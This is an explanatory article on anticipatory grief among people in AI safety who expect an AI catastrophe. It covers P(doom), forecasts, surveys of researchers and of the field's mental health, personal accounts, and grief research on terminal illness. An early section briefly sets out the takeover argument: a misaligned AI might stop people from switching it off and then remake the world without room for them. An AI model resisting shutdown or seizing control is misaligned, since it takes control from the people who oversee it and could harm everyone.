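# Anticipatory grief over an expected AI catastrophe

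## Grief and the expectation of an AI catastrophe

Some people who work on AI safety expect AI to kill humanity, or permanently take control of the future from it, within their lifetimes. Some of them call what they feel about this grief, although the word usually refers to losses that have already happened. Many AI researchers think such a catastrophe is unlikely.

### Grief, mourning and bereavement

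Grief is the emotional, mental and bodily response to a loss. A grieving person may feel sadness, longing, anger or numbness, be unable to concentrate, and sleep and eat badly. Mourning is what people do, alone or with others, to express a loss and adapt to it, such as holding a funeral, visiting a grave or telling stories about the dead. Bereavement is the situation of having lost someone to death. A woman is bereaved from the day her husband dies, whatever she feels that day, and her grief may last years longer than the mourning her community expects of her.

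People can also grieve over losses other than a death, such as a divorce, infertility, the loss of a home or career, or the loss of a future they had counted on. Grief can also begin before a loss. Relatives of a dying person often begin to grieve while the person is still alive, and psychologists call the part of this grief that concerns future losses "anticipatory grief".

An AI catastrophe would be an unusual object of anticipatory grief because it could kill both the griever and everyone else who might have mourned. If it caused human extinction, people could only grieve it beforehand. This is one reason some AI safety writers compare themselves to patients with a terminal diagnosis.

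### AI catastrophe, P(doom) and timelines

An AI catastrophe here means an outcome in which advanced AI kills most or all people or permanently takes control of the future from them. The usual argument for fearing one starts from the leading AI companies' aim of building systems that outdo people at nearly everything. Engineers train these systems on data instead of writing their behaviour line by line, and nobody has a method that guarantees a trained system will pursue the goals its makers intended. AI safety researchers call this the alignment problem. A system that had other goals and was better than people at planning and persuasion might stop anyone from switching it off, since it could not reach its goals once off. It might then use the world in ways that leave no place for people. Some sceptics expect AI to remain a tool with no drives of its own, and others think people will always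 be able to turn it off.

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's estimate of how likely an AI catastrophe is. It is a degree of belief, since there are no earlier cases to count. Published estimates range from nearly 0 to nearly 100%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99% and the AI researcher Yann LeCun at effectively zero.

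Part of that spread comes from the word "doom". According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), some estimates refer to human extinction, some to permanent disempowerment and some to existential catastrophe in general. The difference also affects what people grieve. A mother who expects extinction expects to lose her children, while one who expects disempowerment may think they will live long lives in a world that humans no longer control.

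Estimates of P(doom) also vary with the assumptions behind them. Suppose someone thinks superintelligence (AI that can do practically everything better than people) has a 50% chance of arriving this century and, if it arrives, a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe. That person can honestly report a P(doom) of 40% assuming superintelligence arrives, or 20% overall.

A timeline is a forecast of how long some milestone in AI will take to arrive. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several milestones people may have in mind, including an AI with some particular ability, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, a visible takeover, and the death of everyone. A short timeline does not always go with a high P(doom), the probability a person assigns to an AI catastrophe. Some people expect superintelligence within a few years and expect it to go well, while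 others think it is decades away and probably fatal.

### Expectations in late 2026

On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. By this they mean, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the best human researchers without any AI. They write for the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the group's shortest timelines, had given such an AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They changed their minds mainly because of a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that AI progress at the company Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself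 accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

This forecast is about what AI will be able to do. It becomes a forecast of danger only if one also believes, as Lifland and colleagues do, that the companies are not on track to align such a system. Kokotajlo's own reaction was fear, sadness and anger, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article about the forecast. All three feelings are common in grief but also outside it.

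Two weeks later, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. She spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. The article describes fears about release and control and gives no odds of extinction. Its two dozen or so sources also cannot show what share of the staff agrees with them.

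In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, agreed and put the probability above 10% within ten years. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also reports critics' response that the companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and invite regulation that favours them. That motive fits a company better than an employee who has just left one, though outsiders cannot check what the insiders have seen.

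People use the word "expect" loosely. The lower bound of Hubinger's estimate leaves nearly a 90% chance that humanity survives the decade, while Yampolskiy puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%.

Even people who follow AI closely disagreed about the November forecasts. Mowshowitz thought the shift towards shorter timelines was in the right direction, but he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50% and warned that some people were overreacting. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation that Patel (2026) published on 27 November, the researcher Ege Erdil put the chance at about 20% that an intelligence explosion (a burst of very fast progress in which AI improves AI) would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%. Erdil's median date for the full automation of work was 2040.

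### What AI researchers in general think

Most AI researchers do not work on safety, and as a group they are less alarmed, though how much less depends on the question. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked some of them how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, which implies that a minority gave much higher figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares these figures with those from an audience at Harvard University who had chosen to attend an event on the subject. Before the event, the audience's median answer to a slightly altered question was between 40 and 60%.

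In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), a team at University College London, object that questions of this kind treat researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that the resulting numbers hide how varied and uncertain researchers' opinions are. They asked an open question instead, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had recently published papers in AI and related fields. The final sample was 4,260 people, of whom 3,718 answered the open question.

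Existential risk appeared in only 3.4% of the answers, or about 126. Malicious use of AI was the most common concern (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Elsewhere in the survey, 87% of the researchers said AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% said the risks were greater.

The 3.4% probably leaves out some people with related fears. Another 4.0% of answers concerned alignment and control, and 1.0% concerned the disempowerment of humans, but these shares can't simply be added because one answer could fall into as many as three categories. Karanam, the team member who sorted most of the answers, grants in a plain-language account, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, that the figure for existential risk alone is incomplete. About half of the researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence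 (AGI), which the survey left undefined, is inevitable. Of those who agreed, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed.

A researcher who gives extinction a 5% probability may still name misinformation as their top worry, because misinformation is already here. The London result therefore does not contradict the 2023 survey, but it does suggest that few AI researchers worried most about an AI catastrophe in the summer of 2024. The fieldwork is more than two years old, however, and the field has changed greatly since. In addition, 77% of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations, whereas the warnings of late 2026 came largely from inside companies.

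Field took a third approach, emailing 1,090 people with machine learning experience to ask how far they agreed with a set of statements. He received 111 responses, two thirds of them from academics. Of these respondents, 77% agreed that "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", but 43% agreed that "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". These figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. A person can consistently think that a danger deserves attention and that claims about it go beyond the evidence. The survey also found that 42% agreed that AGI (here meaning AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists) "is too far away to be worth worrying about".

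The safety researchers in the sample tended to disagree that the risks are overstated, averaging 1.57 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), while academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. But there were only about ten safety researchers, and most came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. Field also found that the least worried respondents knew least about the basic concepts of AI safety, and he concludes that people working in AI safety should explain it better. The same correlation would appear if people who were already worried went on to read about the subject.

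The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives more recent estimates from a standing panel of AI experts. In May and June 2026, the panel estimated how likely AI is to cause, by 2100, a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median estimate was 2% if AI progresses slowly, and 10% if by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. This threshold is far lower than the death of most or all people, though the question leaves out a loss of control in which people survive. The second scenario is fairly close to what the AI Futures Project now expects, but even under that assumption the median expert thinks a catastrophe of this size is improbable. The disagreement is thus partly about how fast AI will progress and partly about what very capable AI would do.

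### Three questions about the grief

None of these surveys included a question about grief. The London question comes closest because worry is an emotion, but a person can worry about a danger without treating anything as lost. Agreeing that researchers "should be concerned" is a judgement about duty, which a person can make without feeling anything. The surveys show that a minority of AI researchers foresee an AI catastrophe, but not what that minority feels.

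Three questions remain. Is grief the right word for what these people describe, when the loss is uncertain and still to come? How does it differ from illness, especially depression and anxiety, which can look similar and may need treatment? If it is grief, what does research on grieving people predict about how these people will cope and how well they will go on working and living?

None of these questions depends on how likely an AI catastrophe is, and the following sections take no position on its likelihood. People can feel real grief over a loss that hasn't happened, as a family does when it is wrongly told that a soldier has died. The harder problem is that almost no study has measured grief in people who expect an AI catastrophe. Most of what researchers know about grief before a loss comes from studies of dying patients and their caregivers. The closest evidence on threats to everyone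 comes from people who feared nuclear war or fear climate change. How well this evidence applies to AI depends on how similar the situations are.

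## What people in AI safety say they are mourning

One father who expects AI to kill everyone within the next decade or two describes what he feels as chronic grief. He compares it to having a loved one with a terminal illness, who has a small but uncertain number of years to live and for whom no known treatment works. In his case, he has the illness too, and so does everyone he loves or could ever love. He puts the chance that things still go well at perhaps 3% or 5%.

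Other people in AI safety are less certain of a catastrophe. They expect to lose different things, and some describe quite different feelings. They have written mostly in personal essays and forum posts, which can show what these feelings are like but not how common they are.

### Their own lives

This father doubts that he ever strongly felt he would die until he came to expect an AI catastrophe. As a religious child, he believed he had an immortal soul. After he gave that up, he came to believe that science could defeat ageing and that he and the people he loved might live for thousands of years. A speech at his wedding in 2015 described a time "when the lovers never need to die". He cries because he no longer believes it will come.

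He is mourning both the rest of a normal lifespan and the much longer life he had hoped for. Someone with the same P(doom) who had never hoped to live past 85 would have less to grieve.

This father says he also can no longer take comfort, as most dying people can, in knowing that the people and things he cares about will carry on without him.

### Children and descendants

One father had thought that nothing could feel much worse than expecting to lose everything he valued, until he had a daughter. He doesn't know whether she will reach adolescence, and he feels that he brought her into a doomed world. His wife wrote the baby a letter saying that they might not be able to offer her a good world, or one that would last much longer. They hoped to give her a good childhood, and at least "a house filled with love".

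A mother in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and from which many AI safety researchers come, has a similar fear for her son. For most of her adult life, her greatest fear was that her husband would die. Imagining his death hurts slightly less if she imagines dying too, but this doesn't help when she thinks about her son. If everyone died at once, she would never have to live without him, but he would still miss his adulthood, which is what she can't bear.

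She is much less certain than the father. When a friend's spouse received a diagnosis with a 1% chance of death, the news hit her hard, and she realised that she could not confidently say humanity's odds were even that good. Another friend consoled her by pointing out that AI might lengthen her son's life on average, because he could live so much longer if things went well. For the father, the prospect of such a long life makes the loss greater.

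Another father, who lectures on global catastrophes and has a two-year-old son, says he thinks about the danger every day but it doesn't bother him very much. His son began life in neonatal intensive care, with worse odds than the father now gives humanity, and is healthy today.

People who have not been born yet matter a great deal in arguments for preventing extinction, but they feature little in these accounts. The mother says she thinks the worst thing about an AI catastrophe is the loss of trillions of years of value, but her feelings are mostly about her son. She says only that some people probably feel that larger loss deeply. Luisa Rodriguez hosted a 2026 podcast episode on the psychological toll of working on such risks for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that address global problems. She suspects that people grieve both for those alive now, who would miss future joys,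 and for all those who would never exist, but she offers this as a guess about other people.

### Ordinary life

Ordinary life can be lost without a catastrophe. Jiao (2026), in *Elegy for What's Left of the Normal*, describes "mourning the normal that hasn't ended yet" while finishing a degree in Chicago. Jiao worries that AI will destroy humanity but also has hope, and mourns without dreading the future. The feeling is like that of someone about to move to another country who starts to notice the inside jokes in a friendship that is about to change.

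On a class visit to a museum, an archaeologist showed Jiao the notebook of James Henry Breasted, America's first professor of Egyptology, and joked that she hoped her own would be on display in a hundred years. Jiao's first thought was that the profession would hardly exist by then, since robots would do the digging and AI the deciphering. Jiao then felt admiration for the archaeologist, who had recently deciphered embalming recipes on the outsides of excavated jars, a skill that must have taken years to acquire. Jiao expects to lose slow, patient scholarship as a way to spend a life, and some of it is already gone. Jiao used to work through old seminar notes on a blackboard in the mathematics library, but now mostly learns from the AI model Claude and feels a little guilty about it.

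Jiao is grieving over a loss still to come, but the loss is not an AI catastrophe, because Jiao would lose the same things if AI cured every disease and harmed nobody. Jiao is also nearly sure of the change, as the first father is nearly sure of extinction. These two use the words "mourning" and "grief", while the mother, who is unsure, writes of horror and sadness. Three essays are too few to establish a pattern, but it would make sense if people grieved more easily for what they no longer expected to keep.

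Others lose their reasons for ordinary effort. A psychotherapist who treats people in AI safety describes an engineer at an anti-ageing company, changing details to hide his identity. The engineer believed AI would soon either destroy humanity or end ageing without his help, so he quit. He sometimes wondered whether to bother investing, exercising or flossing. His trouble sounds more like a loss of meaning than grief, since he doesn't seem to long for anything.

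### Trust in other people

The first father also thinks less of humanity than he used to. He thinks people are doomed because they could not refrain from building something dangerous, and because too many of them believe whatever is pleasant and convenient. Someone else who tried to help with AI safety reports a similar sadness at how badly the world directs its resources. It felt much more visceral than anything they had felt in earlier work on poverty and animal welfare.

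People can grieve over lost trust, as they do after a betrayal in a marriage, but in these accounts grief is hard to separate from anger. The mother suggests that some people may feel angry and betrayed because humanity put short-term profit ahead of its own survival, though she does not report feeling this herself. People can also lose trust well before any catastrophe, and they may have good reason to, even if the catastrophe never comes.

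### Fear and disorientation

Many of the strongest statements from people in the field are about fear. Jacob Coxon told the BBC after leaving Anthropic that staff still at the company were frightened too. He added that without a slowdown soon there was "a strong chance" of humanity ending in the near term, according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026). He thought people could still reduce the danger, and his warning doesn't imply that he was already mourning.

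Disorientation is common among the friends whose reactions the mother collected. One compares his life to crossing a very high glass bridge. Most of the time he looks ahead and everything seems normal, but when he looks down, vertigo overwhelms him. He is cheerful by nature and finds this stressful rather than harrowing. The comparison fits the mother's experience too. Another friend can no longer make ordinary plans, because nobody can picture what parenting will involve at each stage of a child's life.

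A few of the reactions she describes come closer to grief. One friend has bouts of tears when thinking through what the future might look like. Another was low and depressed for a couple of months after AI progressed faster than expected, while coming to terms with a more dangerous world. She describes each friend in only one sentence, which is too little to tell whether either was grieving. She also knows at least one person with short timelines and a high P(doom) who stays calm by deliberately thinking "we will win".

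People in AI safety also use the word "grief" for much smaller losses. Rodriguez says on the podcast that she had to grieve the part of herself that wanted to work 80 hours a week, because she also wanted to be a mother. Someone who mentions grief may therefore mean the loss of a hoped-for career or an ideal of themselves, rather than extinction.

### Grief that other people don't recognise

Most people know roughly what to do after a death, such as send a card, attend the funeral and excuse the widow from work. The mother observes that nobody has a similar script for expecting the world to be transformed or to end.

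Kenneth Doka, an American scholar of ageing and grief, introduced the term "disenfranchised grief" in the 1980s for grief that the people around the griever do not recognise as legitimate. They may not recognise the relationship (a secret lover who dies), the loss (a miscarriage or the death of a pet) or the griever (a small child, or someone with dementia). The griever then grieves without the sympathy, time off and rituals that help other people bear a loss.

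Some people in AI safety find that others dismiss their fears. A couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risks told Rodriguez that these patients often feel cut off, because friends and family think they are alarmist or weird, or have joined a cult. In one of the psychotherapist's disguised cases, an anxious woman saw another therapist, who treated her fear of AI as irrational. She came away more anxious, feeling that even her therapist did not understand her.

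But these cases differ from Doka's, because an AI safety researcher's sceptical relatives are rejecting a forecast rather than enforcing a rule about who may grieve or over what. They think nothing is going to be lost, and they might readily comfort the researcher if they believed otherwise. The friends of a woman who has miscarried, by contrast, agree that she was pregnant, even if they think she should be over it by now. The lack of sympathy may still feel much the same to the researcher.

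Spencer Greenberg, the founder of ClearerThinking.org and Rodriguez's guest, thinks most friends can sympathise with the feeling even if they reject the belief. But Rodriguez suspects that some of her own friends and relatives would just find her hard to relate to. If Greenberg is right, part of the isolation comes from arguing about the forecast when the person wanted comfort.

Doka's idea applies better to the silence among people who share the forecast. The mother says that her community discusses probabilities and threat models far more than feelings. People fear sounding extreme if they show strong emotion and callous if they show none, and many worry about having the wrong reaction. She keeps quiet mainly because the prospect horrifies her, and she doesn't want to think about it or upset others. Everyone in such a group may agree that there is a loss to grieve but have no accepted way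 to grieve together.

Loneliness in AI safety also has causes other than unrecognised grief. Some people live far from the cities where most of the field works. The therapists also told Rodriguez about patients who could no longer relate well to close friends after disagreeing over an important question. Her examples are how soon superintelligence will arrive and whether it is acceptable to work for a leading AI company.

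### How common the feelings are

The best available figures come from a survey that Greenberg's team ran for the podcast he and Rodriguez recorded in June 2026. Rodriguez puts the number of respondents at about 80. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, because some questions were optional and some people dropped out. Most respondents were aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years. They worked on causes including AI, other existential risks, animal welfare and the effective altruism community.

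The team gave respondents a list of psychological challenges and asked which ones they faced in their work. The median respondent chose six.

| Challenge | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
| Impostor syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough for one's position) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
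| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Relationship difficulties | 28% |
| Fear of death | 22% |

Fifty-two percent said such problems hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had at least considered cutting back or leaving. Yet very few appeared to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depression. Greenberg's explanation is that the work is hard on most people without making them ill.

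None of the results Greenberg reported was about grief. Rodriguez raised the subject by asking how often "a kind of grief" about possible human extinction had come up along with fear of death, and he answered with the figure for fear of death, which was 22% of 80 respondents, or about 18 people. That item covered the respondent's own death as well as the deaths of loved ones and others. When respondents described their challenges in their own words, about 9%, or perhaps seven people, mentioned fear of death. A question about fear of death is a poor substitute for one about grief, because Jiao, who mourns without dread, would have had no obvious item to choose.

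The 29% figure needs similar care because the survey combined hopelessness and depression in a single item. Some of those respondents may also have been thinking of factory farming, where the suffering is already happening rather than expected. The sample was self-selected, which could bias the figures in either direction. People who were struggling had more reason to respond, but those who had already left the field because of the strain probably missed the survey.

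A few respondents complained that they had no way to say the work had improved their mental health. Several people said their anxiety fell once they started doing something about the problem.

The therapists Rodriguez spoke to gave accounts that broadly match the survey. Some patients feel a high when they first take these risks seriously, because they have learned something that seems important and found a purpose. Later, many live in a constant low-grade state of emergency, compulsively checking the news and feeling unable to stop working. This can become burnout, and some patients grow hopeless or nihilistic as the problem proves harder than they had thought. Others struggle to decide whether to have children or save for retirement. Rodriguez does not list grief among the complaints the therapists described, but she is relaying conversations with only a couple of them.

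### Is it the expected catastrophe or the job?

Even the distress the survey did find may have little to do with an expected AI catastrophe. One critic of the usual interpretation compared the results with studies of early-career academics, which an AI model had found. In a *Nature* survey of 7,600 postdocs, 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. A meta-analysis covering 15,626 doctoral students found clinically significant symptoms of depression in 24% and of anxiety in 17%. Among 222 doctoral researchers in Berlin, 24% were severely or very severely lonely, though that study took place during the Covid pandemic.

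Academics and AI safety researchers both tend to be ambitious young people who work long hours and compete for status. One critic argued that it is flattering for people in AI safety to blame their distress on the importance of their work, when poor boundaries and insecure jobs might explain much of it.

Someone else replied that academia is notorious for low pay and for producing more PhDs than it has jobs for. AI safety has plenty of money by comparison. If people in AI safety are just as distressed without those pressures, something else must be causing their distress, and the expectation of catastrophe is an obvious candidate.

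The critic answered that much of the work in AI safety is insecure too. MATS, a well-known training programme for AI safety researchers, accepted about 15% of applicants around 2024 and more recently between 4 and 7%. By one estimate, organisations devoted to AI safety had about 1,100 full-time jobs in 2025, while another estimate projected between 2,000 and 2,500 places on research fellowships in 2026. Many of those fellowships last only a few months, after which people have to apply for the next grant or job. The two estimates therefore measure different things, but they make it hard to argue that the field has escaped academia's problems.

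The present figures can't settle this argument. Greenberg's respondents chose problems from a list, whereas many of the academic studies measured symptoms. His respondents might even look healthier than doctoral students on clinical measures, since so few of them seemed to have a disorder. A better test would be to give both groups the same questionnaire and ask the AI safety researchers about their P(doom) and job security, to see which is more closely related to distress.

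The critic's argument makes burnout and loneliness weaker evidence of grief, because short contracts can cause both. It applies much less to the personal accounts, such as a father's doubt that his daughter will reach adolescence, which job insecurity doesn't explain.

The most prominent press report on the subject also describes work pressure. On 22 September 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that several employees of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the most advanced AI models, had taken leave or received professional counselling because of mental health difficulties. Four people familiar with the matter pointed to the intense testing before each new generation of models and to how quickly AI was spreading and improving, according to *“우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가”…'AI 위험' 부담 얼마나 크길래, 개발자 줄줄이 병가·퇴사* (이, 2026), a Korean article about the report. The Korean headline adds that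 AI developers are going on sick leave and resigning one after another.

The strain is evidently serious for some of these employees. But we can't work out a rate from "several", and the Korean account describes anxiety and exhaustion rather than grief. An employee might ask for a month of leave because she has spent too many weekends testing models or because she is mourning her children's future, so the leave alone isn't evidence of grief.

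## Anticipatory grief in terminal illness

Researchers have studied grief before a death for about eighty years, mostly in the relatives of people with a terminal illness. They still disagree about what to call it and what it includes. This limits how well their findings apply to grief over an expected AI catastrophe, because many studies of "anticipatory grief" have mainly measured distress over losses that had already happened, and people who expect an AI catastrophe have suffered few such losses.

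### From Lindemann to Rando

In *Symptomatology and management of acute grief* (1944), the psychiatrist Erich Lindemann described grief as a syndrome with its own physical and mental symptoms, drawing on his work with survivors of the Cocoanut Grove nightclub fire in Boston. He also introduced the term "anticipatory grief" after noticing that some relatives of soldiers in the Second World War went through the phases of grief while the soldiers were still alive.

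Lindemann's explanation came from Freud, who thought that mourners must do "grief work", gradually detaching themselves from the person they have lost. On this view, someone who expects a death can start the work early, so a woman who grieves through her husband's last year should have less grieving left to do as a widow. Later studies have mostly failed to confirm this.

Thirty years later, the psychiatrist C. Knight Aldrich (1974), in *Some Dynamics of Anticipatory Grief*, broadened the term to mean any grief that occurs before a loss rather than at or after it. This definition applies whether or not early grief is useful. It covers relatives and also the dying, whose own grief Aldrich had written about in 1963. But it doesn't specify which loss the grief must precede. A man whose wife has had a severe stroke may already have lost their conversations, while her death is still to come.

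Robert Fulton, a sociologist at the University of Minnesota, doubted that grief before a death was the same as grief after it. In *Anticipatory Grief* (1980), he and Gottesman criticised the research for inconsistent theories and methods. Lemos Dekker, in *Anticipatory Grief in Dementia* (2022), quotes their view that anticipatory grief is "not simply grief begun in advance", since it differs from later grief in duration and form.

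In *A comparison of spousal anticipatory grief and conventional grief*, Gilliland and Fleming questioned the spouses of terminally ill patients before and after the death, and compared them with the spouses of chronically ill people and of fairly healthy people. Grief before a death tends to involve more anger and more loss of emotional control than grief after it, according to *Anticipatory grief and experience of providing at-home palliative care among informal caregivers*, a study of Croatians nursing a dying spouse. That is understandable, since a caregiver may still have to argue with doctors or with a spouse who refuses medicine.

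Fulton later came to doubt that the concept had much value for theory or practice. In *The social construction of anticipatory grief*, Fulton (no relation), Madden and Minichiello (1996) argued that people had accepted the idea mainly on the authority of medicine, which looks for predictable symptoms. They thought the idea needed more scrutiny now that doctors could diagnose terminal illnesses such as AIDS early and keep patients alive longer.

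In a 1988 paper, the psychologist Therese Rando argued that anticipatory grief exists but that its name is a misnomer. People also grieve over past and present losses, she argued, whereas "anticipatory" suggests only future ones. A woman whose husband is dying of cancer may grieve for the strong man he was before he fell ill, for the evenings he now sleeps through, and for the years she will spend without him.

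Rando went on to develop a much wider concept, anticipatory mourning. *The Endless Grief in Waiting*, a study of the relatives of missing people in Italy, lists the seven operations she included in it:

- grief and mourning
- coping
- interaction
- psychosocial reorganisation
- planning
- balancing conflicting demands
- helping the patient to have an appropriate death

This is a good description of what a family does during a terminal illness, but much of what it describes isn't grief. For example, a son can plan a funeral efficiently while feeling very little.

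### Eighteen terms and thirty definitions

Singer, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *An examination and proposed definitions of family members' grief*, searched six databases for studies of relatives' grief before a death from a life-limiting illness. The 134 articles that met their criteria used more than 18 terms and 30 definitions, and often defined the same term, such as "anticipatory grief", differently.

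Some of the disagreement is about timing. *Pre-loss grief experiences of adults* (Fee, Hanna and Hasson, 2021) describes a proposal to reserve "anticipatory grief" for the period between 6 and 18 months before the death, and to use "pre-death grief" for the whole illness. Rando had considered the same range the best length for such grief. The definition is odd because nobody can tell whether a woman's grief for her husband qualifies until he has died.

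Others disagree about what the word "anticipatory" implies. *Do we need to change our understanding of anticipatory grief in caregivers?* (2016) questioned the concept because early grief did not seem to prepare people as Lindemann had expected. *Factors associated with pre-loss grief and preparedness in relatives*, a study of relatives of people with cancer, therefore uses "pre-loss grief", which means only that the grief comes before the death. It treats preparedness, or how ready a relative feels for the death, separately. A daughter who has arranged the funeral and said her goodbyes can still be grieving intensely.

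Singer and colleagues proposed one umbrella term with two parts. They call all of a relative's grief before the death "pre-death grief", and divide it by the time of the loss:

- **Anticipatory grief** is about the future. It consists of separation distress and worry about a future in which the ill person is no longer physically present.
- **Illness-related grief** is about the present. It is grief over current and ongoing losses during the illness.

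This is narrower than Rando's concept because it leaves out planning and practical coping. It also limits the word "anticipatory" to grief about something that has not happened yet.

*Longitudinal Trajectories of Grief Before and After Bereavement*, a Chinese study, has adopted both of the new definitions. Reynolds (2026), an interfaith chaplain writing for hospital staff, defines anticipatory grief in almost the same words. She describes a daughter at the foot of her mother's bed who keeps asking how much longer her mother has, although the staff have already told her.

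But the older usage persists. NBCC's *Understanding Anticipatory Grief*, from an American body that certifies counsellors, gives the example of someone grieving as a partner with advanced dementia gradually loses speech and memory. The 2022 definitions class this as illness-related grief. Readers therefore have to check which losses a study covered, whatever term its title uses.

### A worked example

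Suppose a retired man is caring for his wife at home. She has had dementia for five years, can no longer follow a conversation, and sometimes mistakes him for her brother.

| What he feels | Kind |
|---|---|
| He misses telling her about his day | Illness-related grief |
| He is heartbroken when she doesn't recognise their daughter | Illness-related grief |
| He dreads living in an empty house after her death | Anticipatory grief |
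| He cries at the thought that she won't live to see their grandson marry | Anticipatory grief |
| He is exhausted because she wakes him four times a night | Strain of caregiving, not grief in itself |
| He is afraid of developing dementia himself | Fear for himself, not grief over her |

Other feelings are harder to classify. He may be sad about the trip to Canada they had planned for this summer and can no longer take. The trip would have been in the future, but he has already lost it, so this is probably illness-related grief. The same difficulty comes up with AI when people stop making plans for a child's adulthood. That adulthood is still to come, but they have already given up the plans.

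The two kinds of grief can also occur together. The anthropologist Lemos Dekker spent 18 months in Dutch nursing homes and interviewed relatives of people with dementia. Irene, whose mother had always been strict about her medicine, realised one day that her mother could no longer manage it. This was already a loss, and Irene also saw where the illness was heading. Another daughter, Els, said that her mother was "completely gone" as someone to talk to about her life, though she was still there. Lemos Dekker concludes that anticipatory grief covers both present and future losses, much as Rando had thought.

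These interviews show that relatives don't experience their grief in two separate parts, but the distinction can still be useful. If the man's wife died tonight, he would stop dreading her death, but he might go on missing their conversations for years. The distinction is even more useful for grief about AI, where people can expect an enormous loss before they have lost much.

Grief before a death is also difficult to express. *Family Anticipatory Grief* (2017) reviewed 29 articles and found ten recurring features, including hope, ambivalence and a focus solely on the patient's care. Relatives often held back their grief because they had to keep functioning for the patient.

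### How researchers measure it

Researchers usually measure grief before a death by asking relatives how far they agree with a list of statements. They use three main types of questionnaire.

The Anticipatory Grief Scale dates from 1991. People rate 27 statements, such as "I have periods of tearfulness as I think about my relative's illness", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), so totals range from 27 to 135. Eight of the statements are positive, such as "I am planning for the future", and agreeing with them lowers the total.

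For almost thirty years researchers used the Anticipatory Grief Scale without properly checking whether its statements measured the same thing. Holm, Alvariza and colleagues (2019), in *Psychometric evaluation of the anticipatory grief scale*, tested it on 270 people in Sweden who were caring for a relative in palliative home care. They used factor analysis, which groups statements that people tend to answer in similar ways. The analysis suggested four groups, but ten statements belonged to more than one group and two belonged to none. Answers to "I feel more competent since my relative was diagnosed with incurable illness" were almost unrelated to answers on the rest of the scale.

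A stranger problem with the scoring is that agreeing with "I feel close to my relative who has incurable illness" lowers a person's grief score, although people usually grieve most for those they are close to. More than 90% of the Swedish caregivers agreed with the statement.

Holm and colleagues cut the scale to 13 statements. Eight are about behaviour, such as sleeping badly and avoiding people, and five are about emotions, such as anger and a sense of unfairness. Scores on the behavioural part correlated strongly with anxiety (0.70, where 1 would be a perfect match) and depression (0.65). Scores on the emotional part correlated much less with either (0.36 and 0.27), so that part may come closer to measuring something specific to grief.

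The 13 statements left in the shortened Anticipatory Grief Scale cover the diagnosis, the illness and how things used to be. None mentions the relative's death or life afterwards, so the scale measures very little of what Singer and colleagues call anticipatory grief. The original 27-statement version isn't much better, and researchers still use it, for example in *Psychological resilience and anticipatory grief in the parents of children with cancer*. The Chinese translation in that study divides the statements into seven dimensions.

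The Marwit-Meuser Caregiver Grief Inventory, from 2002, was written for people caring for someone with dementia. Its full version has 50 statements and its short form 18, with totals from 18 to 90 on the short form. It has three subscales. *Differences in the Experience of Caregiving Between Spouse and Adult Child Caregivers* gives a statement that fits each of them:

- Personal sacrifice burden: "I feel I am losing my freedom"
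- Heartfelt sadness and longing: "I long for what was, what we had and shared in the past"
- Worry and felt isolation: "My friends simply don't understand what I'm going through"

Dehpour and Koffman, in *Assessment of anticipatory grief in informal caregivers of dependants with dementia*, compared seven questionnaires and rated the Marwit–Meuser Caregiver Grief Inventory and its short form highest for quality. However, the inventory's subscales have differed somewhat between studies. Chan, Yap and colleagues (2019), in *The three dimensions of caregiver grief in dementia caregiving*, used a newer grouping that puts worry with sadness and longing instead of with isolation. *The Greek Version of the Marwit–Meuser Caregiver Grief Inventory (MM-CGI)*, which tested 515 caregivers, found a slightly different structure for the full version but confirmed the short form's structure.

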